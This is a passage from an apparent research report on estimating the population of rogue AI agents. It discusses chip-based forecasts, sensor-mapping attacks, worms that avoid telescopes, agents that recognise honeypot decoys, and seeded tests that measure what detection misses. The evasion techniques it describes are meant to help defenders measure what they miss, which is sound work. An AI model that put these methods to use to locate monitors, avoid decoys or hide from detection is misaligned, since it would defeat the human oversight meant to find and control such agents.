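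Capacity figures don't help detect rogue agents. At 35 tokens a second each, the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's mathematics run would need 350,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply that this would take one rack with short inputs and about 34 racks with the longest ones. The calculation covers roughly 48,000 racks. OpenAI's model may need more hardware than Kimi K2.6, but even ten times as much would be less than 1% of those racks.

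### Forecasts of billions and trillions

Li and Bye forecast how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. They estimated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can support. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs nonstop works 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week, so this is equivalent to about 33 to 167 million agents.

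With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that needs less computing power, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound. Both forecasts assume that the hardware is installed and in use, but Li and Bye warn that data centre construction could cause delays and that demand may not keep up.

| Forecast | Number of agents | Based on |
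|---|---|---|
| Li and Bye, best current models | about 33 to 167 million at once | memory shipments and agents per chip |
| Li and Bye, cheaper model | about 1.9 billion at once | the same, with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| IDC, for 2030 | over 2.2 billion active | no published explanation found |
| Investor quoted by Axios | a trillion | size of the human population |

IDC's figure probably refers to agents active on a given day, so it may look higher than Li and Bye's without contradicting it. If 2.2 billion agents each worked for an hour a day, about 92 million would be running at once. Even the chips of late 2025 could support that many under the middle row's assumptions.

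A trillion agents running at once, each using 35 tokens a second, would need 35 trillion tokens a second. That is almost 6,000 times the 6 billion in the middle row. At Epoch AI's growth rate, capacity would take about seven years from the end of 2025 to reach that level. But if a trillion agents started over a day and each ran for 45 seconds, the median length of a turn in Claude Code, only about 520 million would be running at any moment. Chips available at the end of 2026 might support that many.

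## Agents that avoid being counted

If agents try to hide, nearly every count of them changes, but a forecast based on chips does not. Internet measurement has long had this problem. *Tracking the Role of Adversaries in Measuring Unwanted Traffic* (2006), a talk on malicious traffic, mentions Keynote, a company that took measurements from a fixed set of locations. The companies it measured knew those locations and could adjust for them, and attackers have stronger reasons to do the same. Agents can also read about the methods researchers use to find them, as the Tencent-hosted fleet apparently did.

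### Finding the sensors

In 2005, about 2,000 organisations sent firewall records to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which published daily statistics but kept its sensors' addresses secret. Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon (2005), in *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks*, simulated an attacker who sends traffic to many addresses and checks whether it appears in the published statistics.

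The simulated attacker correctly identified all 687,340 monitored addresses. This took almost 34 days over a connection of 1.5 megabits a second and just under three days at 384 megabits a second, a speed that one rented server can now exceed. An attacker who accepted finding only 73% of the sensors needed less than 16 days on the slower connection.

An attacker with a list of the sensors' addresses could avoid the sensors, which lowers a count, or flood them with false activity, which raises it. Bethencourt and colleagues consider the damage essentially permanent, because organisations can't easily change their addresses. They discuss several countermeasures, all of which make the statistics less useful.

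| Countermeasure | Effect on the attacker | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports only with trusted parties | gets no feedback | few people benefit |
| Publish only the most common entries | learns very little | quiet attackers stay off the list |
| Discard four in five records at random | needs about 20 times as much traffic | less detail |
| Delay publication | searches more slowly | warnings come late |

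Discarding records at random does the least harm to a count. If an analyst knows that one record in five is kept, they can multiply the number of remaining records by five, and even a barely active attacker has some chance of appearing in the reports.

Bethencourt and colleagues also advise operators to keep the address ranges they monitor secret. It is too late for the best-known telescopes, which occupy large continuous blocks, to hide their ranges, and some scanners may already be skipping the San Diego telescope.

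### Worms that skip silent addresses

An attacker may be able to recognise a telescope even when its addresses are secret, because they never answer. A large block with no replies is either unused or monitored, so a worm can skip it without missing any potential victims. Abu Rajab, Monrose and Terzis tested this in *Fast and Evasive Attacks* (2006) with a light survey of 69 large address ranges on the real internet. The blocks the survey marked as in use contained 86% to 88% of the relevant source addresses in two independent datasets. The blocks it marked as empty included two large telescopes run by research institutions.

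They then simulated worms that use such a survey to choose targets among 630,000 vulnerable machines. In the first simulation, the worm surveyed the internet before spreading. It never appeared at any of the 256 monitored blocks, and it spread faster than a random worm because it wasted no probes on empty space. In the second, the worm surveyed as it spread. It infected nearly all the vulnerable machines in under 500 seconds, but fewer than 400 of the about 600,000 infected machines sent a probe to any monitor.

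Adding monitors helped only slightly. A larger system of about 34 million addresses received probes from just 1% of infected machines. That system was easily large enough to detect a worm that chose targets at random, since each infected machine would then have had a 95% chance of reaching it within about 1.1 seconds.

A worm can also stop sending probes after it has spread. Ma, Voelker and Savage (2005) designed worms whose copies estimate how many machines are infected and stop searching for more once the number is high enough. A telescope would then record no probes from the worm when its population was largest. Abu Rajab, Monrose and Terzis point out that such a worm is still detectable while it spreads, so a record of the whole outbreak would be far more informative than a count taken afterwards.

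One proposal is to scatter much smaller monitors across many networks. One existing system used only three addresses at each location, in more than 25 countries. Small monitors are hard to find, but early warning would require a great many working together. Monitors could also answer probes, as long as they resemble the real machines around them, since a block where every address answers is as suspicious as one where none does. Organisations could also regularly move their monitors within their own address space.

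Designers of detection systems have often neglected such reactions. Li, Sisodia and Stafford found in *On the Detection of Smart, Self-Propagating Internet Worms* that the designers of most worm detectors they studied had not systematically considered countermeasures by the worms' authors.

### The hidden share

Let h be the share of agents that a method can never observe, however long it runs. If the method observes C agents and makes no false identifications, then

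true number = C / (1 − h)

| Hidden share h | True number if 100 agents are visible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |

Every row gives the same 100 visible agents, so neither the count nor capture–recapture can show which row is right. Errors in h affect the estimate most when h is large. Using 0.98 instead of 0.99 would halve the estimate from 10,000 to 5,000.

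A fall in detections can mean that there are fewer agents or that more of them are hiding. Suppose there were 200 agents last year, half of them hidden, and detections have since fallen from 100 to 50. There could now be 100 agents with half still hidden, or there could still be 200 with 150 hidden.

| Hidden share this year | True number this year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | halved |
| 0.75 | 200 | none |
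| 0.875 | 400 | doubled |

Sometimes a physical constraint limits h. Yan, Chen and Eidenbenz (2010), in *RatBot*, analysed a hypothetical botnet in which some bots hide behind forged addresses. They give the same formula and note that it is useless to researchers who don't know the hidden share. But they also cite a test of about 12,000 volunteers' computers in which only 31% could send messages from an arbitrary forged address. If at most 31% of the botnet's bots could hide this way, 1,000 visible bots would mean a total of at most about 1,450. Nobody has established a similar limit for AI agents.

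Hiding can also make a count too high. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, counting addresses overestimated the botnet's size by a factor of about ten, because each hidden bot used several forged addresses. The number of forged addresses varied so widely between bots that dividing by an average would not have reliably corrected the count. AI agents that invent a new name for every connection would have a similar effect.

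Most methods can still measure something when agents try to avoid them, but usually for a narrower group.

| Method | What avoidance can hide | What remains measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Network telescopes | software that skips monitored blocks | software that probes at random |
| Decoys | agents that recognise or ignore them | a minimum number of agents that took the bait |
| Website logs | agents that pass as people | agents that sign their requests |
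| Public traces | agents that write nothing in public | activity that archives have already saved |
| Provider records | agents whose models run elsewhere | every instance on the provider's own hardware |

### Are AI agents harder to count than worms?

Copies of an ordinary worm run the same program, so one pattern can identify all of them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to vary their code and tactics so much that such patterns will be harder to find and will stop working sooner. They cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, which includes an instruction for a language model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. They also expect malicious agents to be hard to distinguish from the growing number of authorised agents that companies use to run their computer systems, since both can use the same tools.

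PROMPTFLUX calls a model but is not yet an agent that plans an attack, so the prediction is mostly untested. If the prediction is right, detections will lag behind the population even if agents don't deliberately hide.

One reason for doubt is that thousands of varied attacks may still come from a few models and harnesses, each with its own habits. Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of test runs, based only on how it carried out commands. Some attempts to hide also make agents easier to recognise, as the browser tests showed.

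Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each action has a probability d of exposing it, and the actions are independent, the chance that it stays unnoticed for k actions is

(1 − d)^k

If each action has a 2% chance of being detected (d = 2%), an agent has an 82% chance of staying unnoticed after ten actions, but less than a 2% chance after 200. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite supporting modelling in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

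However, the argument works only if d is above zero, meaning the sensor can recognise at least some of what the agent does. If it can't, an agent that takes 200 actions is no more likely to be detected than one that takes ten. Detected agents are therefore likely to be busy or careless, and researchers who treat them as typical would underestimate how well the others hide.

### Experiments with decoys

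*Rouxii* (2026) presents an attacking agent that has information about how to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues report that it correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases with this information and 19% without it. If 1,000 such agents each visited a decoy and left if they recognised it, 810 would stay without the information and 30 would stay with it. Detections would fall by 96% even though the number of agents was the same.

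None of the attack frameworks that *Rouxii* examined had an explicit way to tell decoys from real systems, so this ability does not yet seem to be standard. But an agent may flag a system as a possible decoy without special preparation. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a script may keep attacking a decoy it has selected, while an agent can reconsider and save its budget for another target.

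Suspicion also has drawbacks, at least for people. *Rouxii* cites a study of 130 professional security testers in which those told to expect deception made less progress and put in more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. An agent that avoids every suspicious system will probably also miss some real targets.

Decoys that closely resemble their surroundings can still work. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plans decoys from the source code of the application they protect. The system diverts confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application. In a test against ARTEX, an autonomous attacker, every confirmed break-in happened on the copy.

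An agent can also miss a decoy without trying to avoid it. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes two sessions in which an agent found a real access key that the test system leaked and reached the protected records in six requests. It never touched the decoys because it had no need to look around. After Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one, an agent with a smaller model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions.

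The hidden share was 100% in the first test and 5% in the second, even though neither agent was instructed to hide. The tests placed the decoys differently, but they also used different models, and the second agent knew where to look. The second test had only 20 sessions, so its true hidden share could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

A third test included five attacking agents and one legitimate agent. The defence cut off four of the attackers and the legitimate agent, which had used the fake key although it already held a valid one. An analyst who counted every blocked agent as an attacker would have got the right total of five, but only because the missed attacker offset the false alarm.

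### Changing the sensors

Operators can now move sensors more easily than in 2005, because a decoy on a rented cloud machine can get a new address within minutes. But if an operator moves every sensor at once, a change in the count could come from the new locations rather than from a change in the agents.

Operators would learn more by keeping some decoys in place and comparing them with new ones. Suppose 50 old decoys detect 20 agents in a month, while 50 new decoys of the same design, in similar networks, detect 40. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, so agents are probably avoiding the old addresses. If so, the old decoys miss at least half of the agents that would otherwise visit. Agents that recognise the design would avoid both groups, so operators would also have to vary the design.

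Operators also have to decide how much to publish. Other researchers can't check a result if they know nothing about the sensors, but a full description could help attackers avoid them. Operators can compromise by publishing the details of old sensors after replacing them, or by letting a few outside researchers inspect the current ones in confidence.

### Seeded test agents

A *seeded test* measures how many agents a method misses. Researchers send their own agents past the sensors and record the share detected. Ghifiardi's experiment is a small laboratory version, because the researcher knew an attacking agent was present in every session.

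If a decoy network detects 12 of 20 seeded agents (60%) and 100 unknown ones, the estimated number of unknown agents is 100/0.6, or about 167. With so few seeded agents, the detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which gives a range of roughly 130 to 260.

Testing a method that misses nearly all agents takes far more seeded agents. If the method detected 1% of them, a test with 1,000 would produce about ten detections, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If it detected none, the test would set no upper limit on the population.

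The result also applies only to agents that resemble the seeded ones. If another 500 agents chose their targets carefully and never contacted a decoy, the estimate would still be 167. Researchers should therefore seed agents with varied models, harnesses and goals, instruct some of them to avoid detection, and repeat the test regularly.

Researchers who crawled the Storm botnet found that seeded agents can distort other people's counts. Teams that run decoys could avoid this by privately exchanging lists of their test agents.

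### Combining methods and watching resources

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that no single method will be enough and that defenders should combine several. Combining methods helps less when they miss the same agents. If three methods each miss half of all agents, together they miss only one in eight when their misses are independent, but still half when all three miss the same agents.

The best combinations of counting methods therefore rely on different things that agents need. A second network of login decoys would mostly miss the same agents as the first. Records from a cloud provider would add more, because an agent that ignores decoys still needs a computer to run on.

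An agent can give up a particular habit or piece of code more easily than it can do without computing power and money. It can rewrite its program every hour, but it still needs a model to choose its next step. A small model saves computing power but can make the agent less reliable. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, agents with a small local model sent all 90 of their requests for the protected records to an address that did not exist.

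A small group of agents would use far too little computing capacity to be visible in the world total, so observers would have to look at individual customers. Providers usually investigate accounts that look suspicious, so they are again more likely to miss agents that look ordinary. A provider could also inspect some accounts at random, because looking ordinary doesn't change an agent's chance of being selected.

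If a provider inspected 1,000 randomly chosen accounts and found no rogue agents, it could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, only that fewer than 0.3% of its accounts had rogue agents its inspectors would recognise. If the provider had ten million accounts, up to 30,000 could still have such agents. Lowering that limit to 300 would take about 100,000 inspections, and each would intrude on a customer's privacy.
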